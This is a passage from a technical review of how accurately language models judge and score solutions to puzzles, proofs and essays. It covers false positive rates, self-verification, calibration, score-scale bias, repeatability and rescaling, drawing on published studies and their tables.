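Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4's verdicts on the Game of 24, graph colouring and the two versions of Blocksworld. For each of 1,000 sets of numbers in the Game of 24, they made one correct expression, one with a wrong operation, one with a wrong number and one at random. They added 100 expressions that GPT-4 had produced. The other tests each had 500 candidates, both correct and faulty. They later repeated the tests, prompting GPT-4 to reason step by step before giving its verdict.

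The last two columns of the table follow from their error counts.

| Puzzle and prompt | False negative rate | False positive rate | Correct among all | Correct among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, original | 20.7% | 10.4% | 25% | 72% |
| Game of 24, step by step | 4.3% | 0.2% | 25% | 99% |
| Graph colouring, original | 95.8% | 6.5% | 24% | 17% |
| Graph colouring, step by step | 60.2% | 10.7% | 24% | 53% |
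| Blocksworld, original | 15.5% | 18.6% | 31% | 67% |
| Blocksworld, step by step | 23.9% | 7.5% | 31% | 82% |
| Mystery Blocksworld, original | 97.1% | 0.5% | 21% | 60% |
| Mystery Blocksworld, step by step | 72.8% | about 3% | 21% | about 70% |

The paper also gives GPT-4's overall accuracy on Blocksworld with the original prompt as 71.8%, but its own error counts imply 82.4%.

Step-by-step reasoning nearly eliminated errors in the Game of 24, where checking a solution takes three operations and a look at the numbers used. It helped much less with graph colouring, where the graphs have about 24 edges. The prompt therefore explains part of GPT-4's poor result in the 2023 colouring study, but even when allowed to reason step by step, GPT-4 rejected 71 of the 118 correct colourings. It judged 388 of the 500 candidates correctly, only six more than it would have by rejecting them all.

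On Mystery Blocksworld with the original prompt, GPT-4 accepted only five of the 500 plans, three of them correct. The verifier gain was 39 points, but this measure doesn't account for how few plans were accepted. At that rate, a user would draw about 100 candidates for each one accepted. Five plans are also too few to establish that 60% of accepted plans are correct.

### Right verdicts from wrong arithmetic

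GPT-4 often gave the right verdict on a Game of 24 expression even when it miscalculated the value. It found the correct value of only 49% of the random expressions but gave the right verdict on 95.5% of them. When an expression doesn't equal 24, a miscalculated value is also unlikely to be exactly 24, so GPT-4 still rejects the expression. But when an expression does equal 24, any error in the calculated value makes it look wrong.

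GPT-4's accuracy in calculating the value of the random expressions also rose, from 49% to 60%, when Stechly and colleagues asked only for the value, without mentioning 24 or requesting a verdict. This is a reason to have the model report a value and use a program to compare it with 24.

GPT-4 was least accurate on its own expressions, judging 71% of them correctly, compared with 83% to 96% for the three kinds of altered or random expressions. The published totals imply that at most four of its 29 mistakes were correct expressions that it rejected, so at least 25 were wrong expressions that it accepted. Its false positive rate on its own work was therefore at least 25%, compared with 10.4% for the whole test.

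This matters because, in practice, the model judges real attempts rather than random ones. GPT-4 solved only 5% of its Game of 24 puzzles in one attempt. If it accepted 79% of its correct answers and 25% of its wrong ones, about one in seven accepted answers would be correct, a gain of 9 points over that 5%. The gain on the researchers' prepared mixture is 47 points.

### Judging its own attempts

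Stechly and colleagues also had GPT-4 solve 100 puzzles of each kind, with up to 15 rounds of criticism and revision. Either GPT-4 itself or a checker judged the answers, depending on the version. They also drew separate answers without any criticism. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
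| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 as judge, original prompt | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| GPT-4 as judge, step by step | 32 | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| Checker gives only a verdict | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Checker names the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Checker names every error | not tested | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| 15 separate attempts, checker picks | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| 25 separate attempts, checker picks | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
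| Most common of 15 answers | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

On every puzzle except Blocksworld, GPT-4 with the original prompts did worse when it judged its own answers than when it made a single attempt. It wrongly rejected the smallest share of correct candidates on Blocksworld, so it could keep most of its good plans and still had a chance to replace bad ones.

The step-by-step prompt made self-criticism worthwhile in the Game of 24, raising the success rate from 3% to 32%. That was still six percentage points lower than with the checker that identified the first error, even though GPT-4's verdicts were now 98.8% accurate on the prepared expressions. The prompt also required 17 times as many output tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write), which more than doubled the cost of judging.

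Better verdicts didn't raise the success rate on graph colouring, which went from 2% to 0%. That is a difference of only two graphs, but both rates are far below the 16% from a single attempt. As in the 2023 study, false criticism could still lead the solver away from a correct colouring.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that, in the other puzzles as in colouring, many attempts and a reliable checker matter more than the content of the criticism. Blocksworld fits this conclusion less well, because naming the first error raised the success rate from 60% to 87%, well above the 72% from 25 separate attempts. A plan is a sequence of steps, so the solver can begin repairing it at the first step that fails. In a colouring, changing one vertex to remove a clash can create another clash elsewhere.

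### Open models on Sudoku and 3-SAT

GPT-4 is one model from 2023. Lu and colleagues studied 37 smaller models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Sixteen were base models, which have only learned to continue text, and 21 were post-trained models, which have also been taught to follow instructions or reason. The description of the experiment mentions only 12 base models because the researchers left four Llama base models out of their comparison of models before and after post-training.

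The nine tasks included three that the researchers generated themselves, with 1,000 problems each:

| Task | Size |
|---|---|
| Sudoku | Nine-by-nine grid with 12 blanks |
| 3-SAT | 2 to 8 variables and 2 to 8 clauses |
| Matrix multiplication | Two four-by-four tables of whole numbers from −5 to 5 |

In 3-SAT, the solver sets each variable to true or false. Each clause lists three conditions, such as "a is true" or "b is false", and at least one of them must hold. The other tasks were school and competition mathematics (GSM8K and AIME), common sense (CommonsenseQA), difficult science questions (GPQA), and two sets of questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

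These puzzles are easy, so accurate verdicts on them would not guarantee accuracy on harder ones. The Sudokus have 12 blanks, while Lyria's have 40. The satisfiability problems have eight variables and therefore only 256 possible assignments. If each clause has three different variables, a random assignment satisfies all five clauses about half the time.

The judge received the problem and the answer, reasoned in writing and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". All nine tasks used the same prompt, which described the judge as a teacher and asked about factual accuracy, sound reasoning and completeness. The judge therefore had to get the rules of Sudoku from the puzzle's text. Lu and colleagues discarded replies that did not contain a final answer in the required box, so their figures exclude these failures, which anyone using a judge would have to handle.

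Sudoku, 3-SAT and the two mathematics tasks gained more from judging than the other five tasks, and had higher ratios of judging accuracy to solving accuracy. Lu and colleagues graph the results for individual tasks without printing the values, so the grouping is clearer than the size of the differences.

### Why some tasks gain more

The prompt contains everything a model needs to judge a completed Sudoku grid. The model only has to look for repeated digits in each row, column and box, not work out the missing ones. In 3-SAT, it can substitute the proposed values and check each clause. Factual questions have no comparable procedure, so a model without the relevant knowledge can neither supply the right answer nor recognise it.

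Lu and colleagues also point out that Sudoku and 3-SAT are classic examples of problems that take exponential time to solve but are quick to check. That argument is weak for these puzzles, since a Sudoku with 12 blanks takes little work to solve.

No single explanation fits all nine tasks. Matrix multiplication requires no outside knowledge, yet it is in the group with smaller gains. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an obvious way to check a product without recalculating it. But judging an AIME answer often means solving the problem again too, and AIME is in the group with larger gains. They suggest that some models' post-training may have included similar problems, which would make AIME an unreliable guide.

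### Wrong answers that resemble the judge's own

Judges were more likely to accept a wrong answer when the solver's solutions resembled their own. Lu and colleagues measured this similarity by converting each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then comparing the lists for 24 pairs of models from the same family and 108 pairs from different families. False positive rates rose with similarity in both groups, and verifier gain fell with similarity among pairs from different families.

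A model plausibly accepts its own wrong solutions because it repeats the same mistake when judging them. For example, a model might miss the edge between vertices 6 and 7 and give both the same colour. If it misses the edge again while judging, it will accept the colouring. A model with different weaknesses is more likely to detect the clash. GPT-4's high false positive rate on its own Game of 24 expressions is consistent with this explanation.

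The correlation between a judge's similarity to the solver and its acceptance of wrong answers doesn't prove that the similarity is the cause. Two strong models will produce similar solutions because both are usually right, and the few mistakes a strong solver makes may be hard for any judge to spot. To separate these causes, researchers could give the same wrong answers to several equally capable judges and see whether the one most like the solver accepts the most.

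### Why stronger models gained little from judging themselves

Better solvers were generally more accurate judges, but they didn't gain more from judging their own answers. For Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models, the strongest in the study, the gains were largest when they judged answers from other model families, smaller for answers from the same family and minimal for their own.

Post-training had a similar effect. It raised the average solving accuracy of Qwen3 models by 35.4% and of Qwen2.5 models by 8.2%. It also made both families accept more of their own wrong answers and gain less from judging their own answers. Both gained more from judging other families' answers, and this was especially true for Qwen3.

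Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work before answering, so another check adds little. They found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek models' outputs, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These phrases are weak evidence of real checking, since a model can write "let me check" and then repeat its mistake, but the difference between the model families is very large.

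Part of the pattern would appear even if every judge had the same error rates. The judge from the earlier example, which accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, has a gain of 9 points on its own answers if 90% of them are correct, but 40 points on those of a weaker solver that is right half the time. Lu and colleagues average the gains over all solvers from other families, many of them weaker than the strongest judges. Their advice to choose a judge from another family is therefore better supported by the false positive rates than by the gains.

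Lu and colleagues contrast their results with those of Song and colleagues (2025), who found that gains from self-verification grew with the amount of computation used for pre-training, the stage that produces a base model. In that study, models could not improve themselves on factual recall, but they could on Sudoku if they had enough pre-training. Both results can be true, because Song and colleagues studied only base models from older families, and the older models in Lu and colleagues' study also gained more from judging themselves than Qwen3 and DeepSeek did. More pre-training may make a model a better judge, while later training in reasoning may lead it to do much of the checking as it works out the solution.

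### Timetables and travel plans

Judges can also fail on practical tasks with rules like those of the puzzles. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Analysis of LLM Contributions to Planning*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V2.5 on assigning classes to rooms. Two classes at the same time can't share a room, just as two joined vertices can't share a colour, and each room must be large enough for its class.

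The models were right only 52% to 58% of the time when judging whether a timetable obeyed these rules. When a timetable did obey them, the models also had to judge whether its room use met a set threshold. Claude was right in 93% to 98% of these cases, GPT-4o in 3% to 14% and DeepSeek in 1% to 6%. Results this extreme suggest that each model gave nearly the same answer every time, so Claude's high score may be weak evidence that it can calculate room use.

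On a balanced set of travel plans, GPT-4o was right 45.5% of the time and DeepSeek 48.9%, both close to chance. They did much better on fitness plans, at 84% and 82%, which Li and colleagues attribute to simpler rules with fewer overlaps.

Researchers have concluded that models are better at comparing unfinished plans than at producing complete ones. For timetables, only Claude's results support this. Claude ordered candidate timetables correctly 73% to 75% of the time, compared with 47% to 51% for GPT-4o and 42% to 47% for DeepSeek.

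### Reasoning models as judges of proofs

By late 2025, the best models were much better judges, at least of mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written to recent olympiad-level problems. Experts marked each of the 1,860 steps, and the 29 models judged the same steps. A solution counted as correct only if every step was.

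The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct solutions the judge accepts and the share of wrong solutions it rejects. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%.

| Judge | Single steps | Whole solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 78.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% | 58.9% |

The weaker judges accepted almost everything. Pandit and colleagues report two different averages of the same pair of rates, which together imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps and 86% of the wrong ones. GPT-4, however, rejected nearly all the correct colourings. A judge that is too lenient with proofs may be too strict with puzzles, because a gap in a proof can be hard to spot, while a model checking a colouring can easily report an edge that isn't there.

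### What puzzle-solving tests of 2026 suggest

Several tests from 2026 used harder puzzles and newer models, but they measured whether models could solve the puzzles, not how accurately they judged solutions. They still give some indirect evidence about checking, because a model that reliably checked its answer would not submit an invalid one as a solution.

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 329 problems of 39 types, including graph colouring. The models had to give a solution or state that none existed. Without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right about whether a solution existed in 237 cases, but its full answer was correct in only 61 of them. In the other 176, it correctly said that a solution existed but gave one that failed the check. GPT-5.5 did this 40 times.

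The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 without extended reasoning and selected problems that at least one leading model had failed, so these figures exaggerate how often such errors occur in ordinary use. The model may have suspected that its solution was wrong and submitted it anyway, because the required reply had no option for "unsure". When it could write and run Python programs, its success rate rose from 18.5% to 70.5%.

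Outside checks also helped with pencil puzzles, which are logic puzzles on grids. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026), models worked on a puzzle over many turns while a program checked their positions and identified any broken rule. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 0.3% of the puzzles in a single reply and 30.0% with the checks. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, went from 20.2% to 56.0%. The models also had much more time, with a median of 29 turns over 17 minutes, so the gains can't be attributed to the checks alone.

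The latest models are much better at some of these puzzles. According to *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 extremely hard Sudokus in April 2026, and none of 200 puzzles from a Sudoku variant called Snowflake. In October, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved nearly all of a different set of hard Snowflake puzzles. On the extremely hard Sudokus, many of these newer models' failures were missing answers. Claude Opus 5.5 reached its output limit on 14 of 50 puzzles, and the two GPT models ended in a technical error on 6 and 11. A missing answer doesn't show whether the model would have accepted a wrong grid.

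Some of the older failures lasted into 2026. Models still submitted invalid solutions as valid, and they still did much better when programs did the checking or computing for them. False alarms also persisted on at least one task with explicit rules. Gemini 3.7 Flash wrongly flagged 9.8% of the correct argument graphs in the format test described earlier.

None of these tests shows whether the models of late 2026 still reject correct colourings because they invent edges, or whether they still accept more of their own wrong answers than of other models'. Their solving ability suggests that they would do far better than GPT-4, but on hard puzzles, where few candidates are correct, even a low rate of false acceptances matters. If 1 candidate in 100 is correct and a judge accepts every correct candidate and 1% of the wrong ones, about half of the candidates it accepts will be wrong.

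## Whether the numbers are calibrated and repeatable

Unlike a verdict, which is either right or wrong, a score can be good in one respect and bad in another. A judge may rank candidates perfectly but score them all too high, or it may return the same wrong score on every call.

Closeness to the true score is the easiest property to measure. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score and the true score. The bias is the average of the judge's score minus the true score, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. It is positive if the judge scores too high on average and negative if it scores too low.

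Spearman's rank correlation measures whether the judge puts candidates in the right order. It is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the reverse order. If *d* is the difference between a candidate's place in the judge's ranking and its true place, and there are *n* candidates and no ties:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Repeatability is how consistently the judge scores the same candidate when given the same prompt again. The spread is the standard deviation of those repeated scores. The tie rate is the share of candidate pairs that receive equal scores. Two colourings with the same number of clashes should receive the same score, so only ties between candidates with different true scores count as errors.

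The table shows three invented judges scoring five colourings of a graph with 20 edges.

| Clashes | True score | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 100 | 70 | 60 |
| 6 | 70 | 90 | 75 | 60 |
| 8 | 60 | 80 | 55 | 60 |
| 10 | 50 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| 12 | 40 | 60 | 45 | 60 |
| **Mean absolute error** | | 20 | 7 | 12 |
| **Rank correlation** | | 1 | 0.8 | undefined |
| **Tied pairs, out of 10** | | 0 | 0 | 10 |

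Judge A orders the colourings perfectly but scores each one 20 points too high. It would pick the best candidate, but it would also give full marks to a colouring with four clashes. Judge B is much closer to the true scores but puts two neighbouring pairs in the wrong order. Judge C returns 60 for every colouring, so it can't rank them, even though it is perfectly repeatable and has a smaller error than judge A.

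### A score of 90 and a 90% chance

A colouring with two clashes among 20 edges has a quality score of 90 but no chance of being correct. A judge's estimate that a colouring has a 90% chance of being correct is a different measure, and a single candidate isn't enough to test it. If the judge is calibrated, about nine in ten of the candidates it gives 90% should be correct.

The expected quality score and the probability that a solution is correct can differ even when the judge's estimates are reasonable. Suppose a judge assigns a 90% probability to a Sudoku grid being correct and 10% to it having one wrong cell, which would score 88.9. The expected quality score is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 88.9, or 98.9, while the probability of correctness is 90%. A prompt without a formula should therefore specify which number to report.

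### Favourite numbers and the choice of scale

Researchers have mostly tested numeric scoring on essays, chat replies and mathematics. Their results suggest which faults to look for in a model that scores puzzle solutions, but not how large those faults will be.

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same 2,284 answers on 13 scales and converted every score to a range of 0 to 100. The answers came from tests of mathematics, science, coding, chat and following instructions. On a scale from 0 to 5, the model gave 78.9% of the answers a 5, which may be partly because many of them were right. Its scores on a more unusual scale, from 6.2 to 7.2, are better evidence that it favours a particular number. It gave 58.5% of the answers a 7.0, which converts to only 80 out of 100.

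Ordinary scales had smaller effects. Moving from 0–5 to 0–100 changed the converted score by more than 10 points for 5% of answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and for 24% on IFEval, which tests whether a text obeys explicit instructions, such as a required length. Some of these changes may be due to rounding, because neighbouring whole numbers on a 0–5 scale are 20 points apart after conversion. A puzzle score has an exact answer, like a mathematics problem, but the judge has to combine many small checks, as it does for IFEval. The effect may therefore be larger for puzzles than for MATH-500.

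Telling the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct answer made its scores much more consistent across scales. On MATH-500, the share of scores that differed by more than 10 points between the 0–5 and 6.2–7.2 scales fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. Tang and colleagues' Sudoku prompt already states that 100.0 means correct.

Stronger judges were usually less sensitive to the scale. Kim and colleagues compared the 0–5 scale with one from 0.74 to 1.48 on mathematics and science questions. Changing the scale moved 12.7% of GPT-5.4's scores by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% of scores from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024.

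Adding levels to a scoring scale doesn't always reduce ties. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models score pairs of answers to chat and reasoning prompts, and used the most likely score each time. With 99 levels instead of 9, the tie rate fell from 35% to 24% for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o.

A model's bias towards certain numbers can be measured without giving it a candidate to score. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) describes prompts that ask, in many different wordings, for a random whole number within the scale. Averaging the probabilities that the model gives each number across these prompts shows the bias. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that scores for summaries also depend on the score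 range in the prompt. Models from the same family had similar biases, so he used one model to cancel out another's. This improved the rank correlation with human scores by up to 11.7% in relative terms.

A grading scale that works well for open-ended text can be too coarse for puzzles. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that, across six benchmarks, models agreed best with people on a 0–5 scale and worst on a 0–10 scale. A colouring with one clash among 18 edges has a true score of 94.4 out of 100, or 4.7 out of 5, which rounds to 5 in whole numbers, the same score as a correct colouring.

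### Changes between identical calls

A language model normally picks each token at random, with more likely tokens picked more often. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely token.

*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a small test of temperature on open-ended replies. A judge scored 30 replies five times at each temperature. The average spread of a reply's five scores rose from 0.07 points at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the rank correlation between the average scores and the replies' intended levels stayed near 0.88. The replies came from only three widely separated levels, so the test doesn't show whether a judge could still order two nearly equal candidates.

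A judge's choice between two answers can be unstable too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges compared answers to 29 questions, including coding, writing and reasoning. At temperature 1, each changed its preference in about 14% of repeats on average, and in more than 20% on eight of the questions.

The repeatability test closest to a tour comes from *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to a spacecraft-trajectory problem five times each. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between solutions, was 0.748 for single scores. For the average of five scores, it was 0.937. This is what a standard formula predicts when errors are independent. If *r* is the correlation for one call, averaging *k* calls raises it to:

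*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.748 and *k* = 5, the result is 0.937. Both figures measure only how consistent the judge's scores are with each other, so they would be the same if every score were 20 points too high.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found a large gap between repeatability and accuracy. Two small models used a 0 to 100 scale to score 300 short answers to factual, mathematical, reasoning and writing questions, three times each. Nine people also scored every answer and agreed closely with one another.

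| Judge | Three identical scores | Mean absolute error | Bias | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 97.3% | 27.7 | +23.0 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 18.6 | +9.5 | 0.30 |

The judge with the more repeatable scores was also less accurate. Qwen2.5-7B is one of the models in Lyria, though scoring short answers is a different task from counting clashes.

Repeatability was much lower in other measurements. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.265 for Llama 3.1 and 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1 when each scored a set of chat replies three times. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge can have a low alpha even if it usually repeats its scores exactly. This happens, for example, when it gives 80 to nearly every candidate and its few departures from 80 are random.

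### Generous and strict judges

Tiwari's two judges were generous, but other language models can be strict. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven were stricter than the human graders. On average, Llama 3.3-70B scored 30 points too high and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points too low, yet all 12 models had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Choosing a judge by correlation alone would therefore miss the 219-point gap between these two models.

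The bias can also depend on the candidate. On these essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Sunkavalli warns that errors in the human scores exaggerate this pattern, and in checks on English essays the pattern appeared in only two of four sets.

Random misreadings would produce a similar pattern in graph colouring. On average, the earlier example's judge, which misreads 5% of 24 edges, would overcount clashes most in the best colourings and undercount them if more than half of the edges clashed.

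### Averaging over the score's probabilities

When a language model gives a score of 9, it may have assigned 9 almost all of the probability or only slightly more than it assigned 8. The score alone doesn't show which. For this reason, *TrustJudge* (2025) argues for replacing the most likely score with the average of all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a judge scores two colourings out of 10 and gives these probabilities:

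| Colouring | 8 | 9 | 10 | Printed score | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 70% | 20% | 9 | 9.1 |
| Second | 35% | 60% | 5% | 9 | 8.7 |

The printed scores tie, but the first colouring has a higher average. An average also loses some information, because it is 9 both when a judge is certain to give 9 and when it is equally likely to give 8 or 10.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases a judging method on this idea. The judge model receives two attempts at a task and scores each on a 20-level scale. The levels are letters, so each score is a single token whose probability a program can read. The program averages the levels, weighted by their probabilities, then averages the results over repeated calls and separate criteria.

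They tested the method on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of long tasks that AI agents carry out on a computer's command line. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge, and accuracy was the share of pairs in which the successful attempt scored higher than the failed one.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 score token to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From 1 call to 16 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| From one criterion to three | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

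These are modest gains on agent tasks, where the judge reads a long record of commands and has no formula to apply, so they don't show that the method would help with Sudoku, colourings or tours. The three criteria were whether the attempt met the task's requirements, produced the right output and was free of errors. A colouring judge could score format, clashes and extra colours separately, but a plain average would be risky because a list with a missing entry could still earn two-thirds of the marks by passing the other two tests.

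The method's clearest effect was on ties. With one call, an ordinary judge that printed whole numbers tied 26.7% of the pairs, while the weighted averages never tied. But breaking a tie doesn't always break it correctly. Kwok and colleagues had the judge compare one pair of database tasks 100 times:

| Scoring | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed score, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
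| Weighted average, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Weighted average, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

With ties broken by a coin flip, the printed scores would have given the right order about 56 times. The weighted averages gave the right order more often, but they also ranked the failed attempt first in 23 to 31 comparisons, which the printed scores never did.

Kwok and colleagues describe finer scores as better calibrated, but their main tests measured how well the scores ordered items, not how close they were to a true score. The exception is a test on robot videos, in which weighted averages and eight repeats together reduced the mean absolute error against human labels from 1.11 to 0.72.

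### When written reasoning has already fixed the number

The weighted average only helps if the model still spreads probability over several scores when it writes its answer. A model that has just listed one clash among four edges and applied the formula will put nearly all the probability on 75, so the average will also be about 75. If it missed a clash, the final probabilities won't show the error, because by then the model is only copying its own result.

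Wang and colleagues measured this narrowing on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which people prefer one answer. When GPT-4o wrote a brief explanation before its score, the standard deviation of its score probabilities fell from 10.3% to 3.9% of the scale. Using the average score instead of the most likely one raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% without an explanation, and still raised it from 85.1% to 87.4% with one. A full count of clashes should narrow the probabilities much more than these short explanations of a preference did.

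Kwok and colleagues also tried the method after longer reasoning. Users can't see token probabilities for some leading models, including GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 wrote an analysis and Gemini 2.5 Flash turned it into a score. With one call, this was 80.1% accurate, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores. But GPT-5.5 had tied 10.9% of the pairs, and ties apparently counted as failures. Settling them at random would have given about 80.4%, so the improvement may come entirely from removing ties. Gemini also read both attempts, so it acted as a second judge as well as converting the analysis into a score.

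When a model scores a puzzle solution, the uncertainty is mostly in reading the solution and counting its errors, so repeating the whole evaluation should reveal more than the probabilities the model assigns to the final score. The average may not be the best way to combine the repeated scores. Suppose a colouring has one clash among 18 edges, and ten calls return 94.4 seven times and 88.9 three times. The most common score is correct, but the average is 92.8, which doesn't match any whole number of clashes.

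### Stated probabilities checked against exact ranks

A model can also include a probability in its reply, in words or figures. Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, tested such probabilities in an evolutionary search, the same general kind of search as Lyria. The models played Contexto, a word game that ranks each guess by how similarly it is used to a hidden word, which has rank 1. With each guess, the model gave the probability that the guess would rank in the top 100, and the game then returned the exact rank.

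The calibration error in the table is calculated by sorting the statements into ten bands of stated probability, such as 70–80%, and finding the gap in each band between the average stated probability and the actual success rate. The error is the average of these gaps, with bands that contain more statements counting for more. A perfect rank correlation would be −1, because better guesses have lower ranks.

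| Model | Average stated probability | Actual success rate | Median calibration error | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% | 0.36 | −0.23 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.65 | −0.45 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% | 0.59 | −0.21 |

The models overstated their chances by factors of 4.8 to 9.3. Gemma was the best at giving higher probabilities to better guesses, but its probabilities were also the furthest from the truth.

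The search didn't correct this. It kept the best-ranked proposals, but Pan and colleagues found no sign that these came with more accurate probabilities, or that accurate reporting passed from a proposal to its descendants. The models also wrote a reason for each proposal, which the search passed on to later ones. Replacing that reason with unrelated text, filler or nothing made no detectable difference to the next guesses.

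The study resembles puzzle search in that a program grades every candidate exactly. But Contexto doesn't reveal how it computes its ranks, so the model has to guess, whereas a model judging a graph colouring has every edge and colour in its prompt. The models in the study were also fairly small. The study is stronger evidence against trusting a model's confidence in its own proposals than against trusting a count it has written out.

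### Rescaling on labelled examples

Gemma's probabilities would be easy to improve, much easier than a poor ordering would be. Dividing them all by 6.1 would lower their average to 12.3% without changing their order.

The same approach works for quality scores. Someone collects candidates with known true scores, has the judge score them, and finds the numbers *a* and *b* that make this formula fit best:

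corrected score = *a* + *b* × judge's score

The corrected scores should then be tested on other labelled candidates, because a formula usually fits the examples used to make it better than new ones. For judge A in the invented example, *a* is −20 and *b* is 1, and the correction recovers the true scores exactly. For the colouring judge that misreads 5% of edges, the average score is 5 + 0.9 × the true score. Subtracting 5 and dividing by 0.9 turns 95 back into 100 and 65 into 66.7.

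The formula corrects the average but not the individual mistakes. If the judge classifies all 24 edges of a perfect colouring correctly, the formula raises its score from 100 to 105.6. If it wrongly reports two clashes, the formula raises its score from 91.7 to 96.3.

Sunkavalli measured how much rescaling helps with essays, using the root mean square error on the scale from 0 to 1,000. This measure gives large mistakes extra weight.

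| Correction | Labelled essays | Average error on other essays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Add or subtract a constant | 10 | 167 |
| Add or subtract a constant | 100 | 160 |
| Constant and multiplier | 100 | 154 |

Ten essays were enough to get most of the benefit of a constant correction, but most of the error remained even with 100 essays. Much of it came from disagreements about particular essays, which no general correction can remove.

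A correction also stops being valid when the model changes. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the scores of the same essays by an average of 133 points. Rescoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes that Sunkavalli studied, but detecting the smallest change took about 100 essays.

For puzzles, the labels would normally come from a checker, and if that checker works on every candidate, there is no need to correct the judge's scores. Rescaling them is more useful when exact scores are available for only some candidates, such as tours with few enough cities for a program to find the shortest route. Even then, a correction learned on 10-city tours may not hold for 50-city tours, where the judge is likely to make more mistakes.

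Rescaling can correct for a misreading only if the misreading distorts every score in the same predictable way. For example, a judge might count each clash twice because the table lists each edge twice. Halving its deductions restores the true score, unless the clashes have already brought the score down to 0.

Adjusting the scores with a formula can't correct for a rule that the judge ignores. Suppose a Sudoku judge never compares the grid with the printed clues, so it gives 100 both to the correct solution and to a valid grid that solves some other puzzle. Any formula applied to the score alone gives both grids the same result, whatever the values of *a* and *b*.

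Averaging fails for a related reason. It reduces only errors that vary between calls, and a judge that ignores the clues every time will return 100 every time, so the average is also 100. In Sunkavalli's words, "replication sharpens a biased estimate". The only fix is to add the missing rule to the prompt or have a program check the clues separately.

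## What wrong scores do to selection, search and training

A judge's mistakes matter most when a program acts on the judge's scores. The program might keep the highest-scoring candidate, build new candidates from it or train a model to produce similar ones. A score that is too high is especially harmful, because the program keeps the overrated candidate and builds on it.

### Lyria with a checker and with a model as the judge

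Tang and colleagues compared a checker, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini as scorers of candidates in Lyria's evolutionary search. Qwen2.5-7B produced the candidates each time. The table gives the average true score across Sudoku, graph colouring and travelling salesman puzzles. The last two rows come from their main experiment, in which Qwen2.5-7B made either one attempt at each puzzle or 345 attempts, and exact scores determined which to keep.

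| Method | Problems of each type | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Search scored by a checker | 10 | 84 |
| Search scored by Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 51 |
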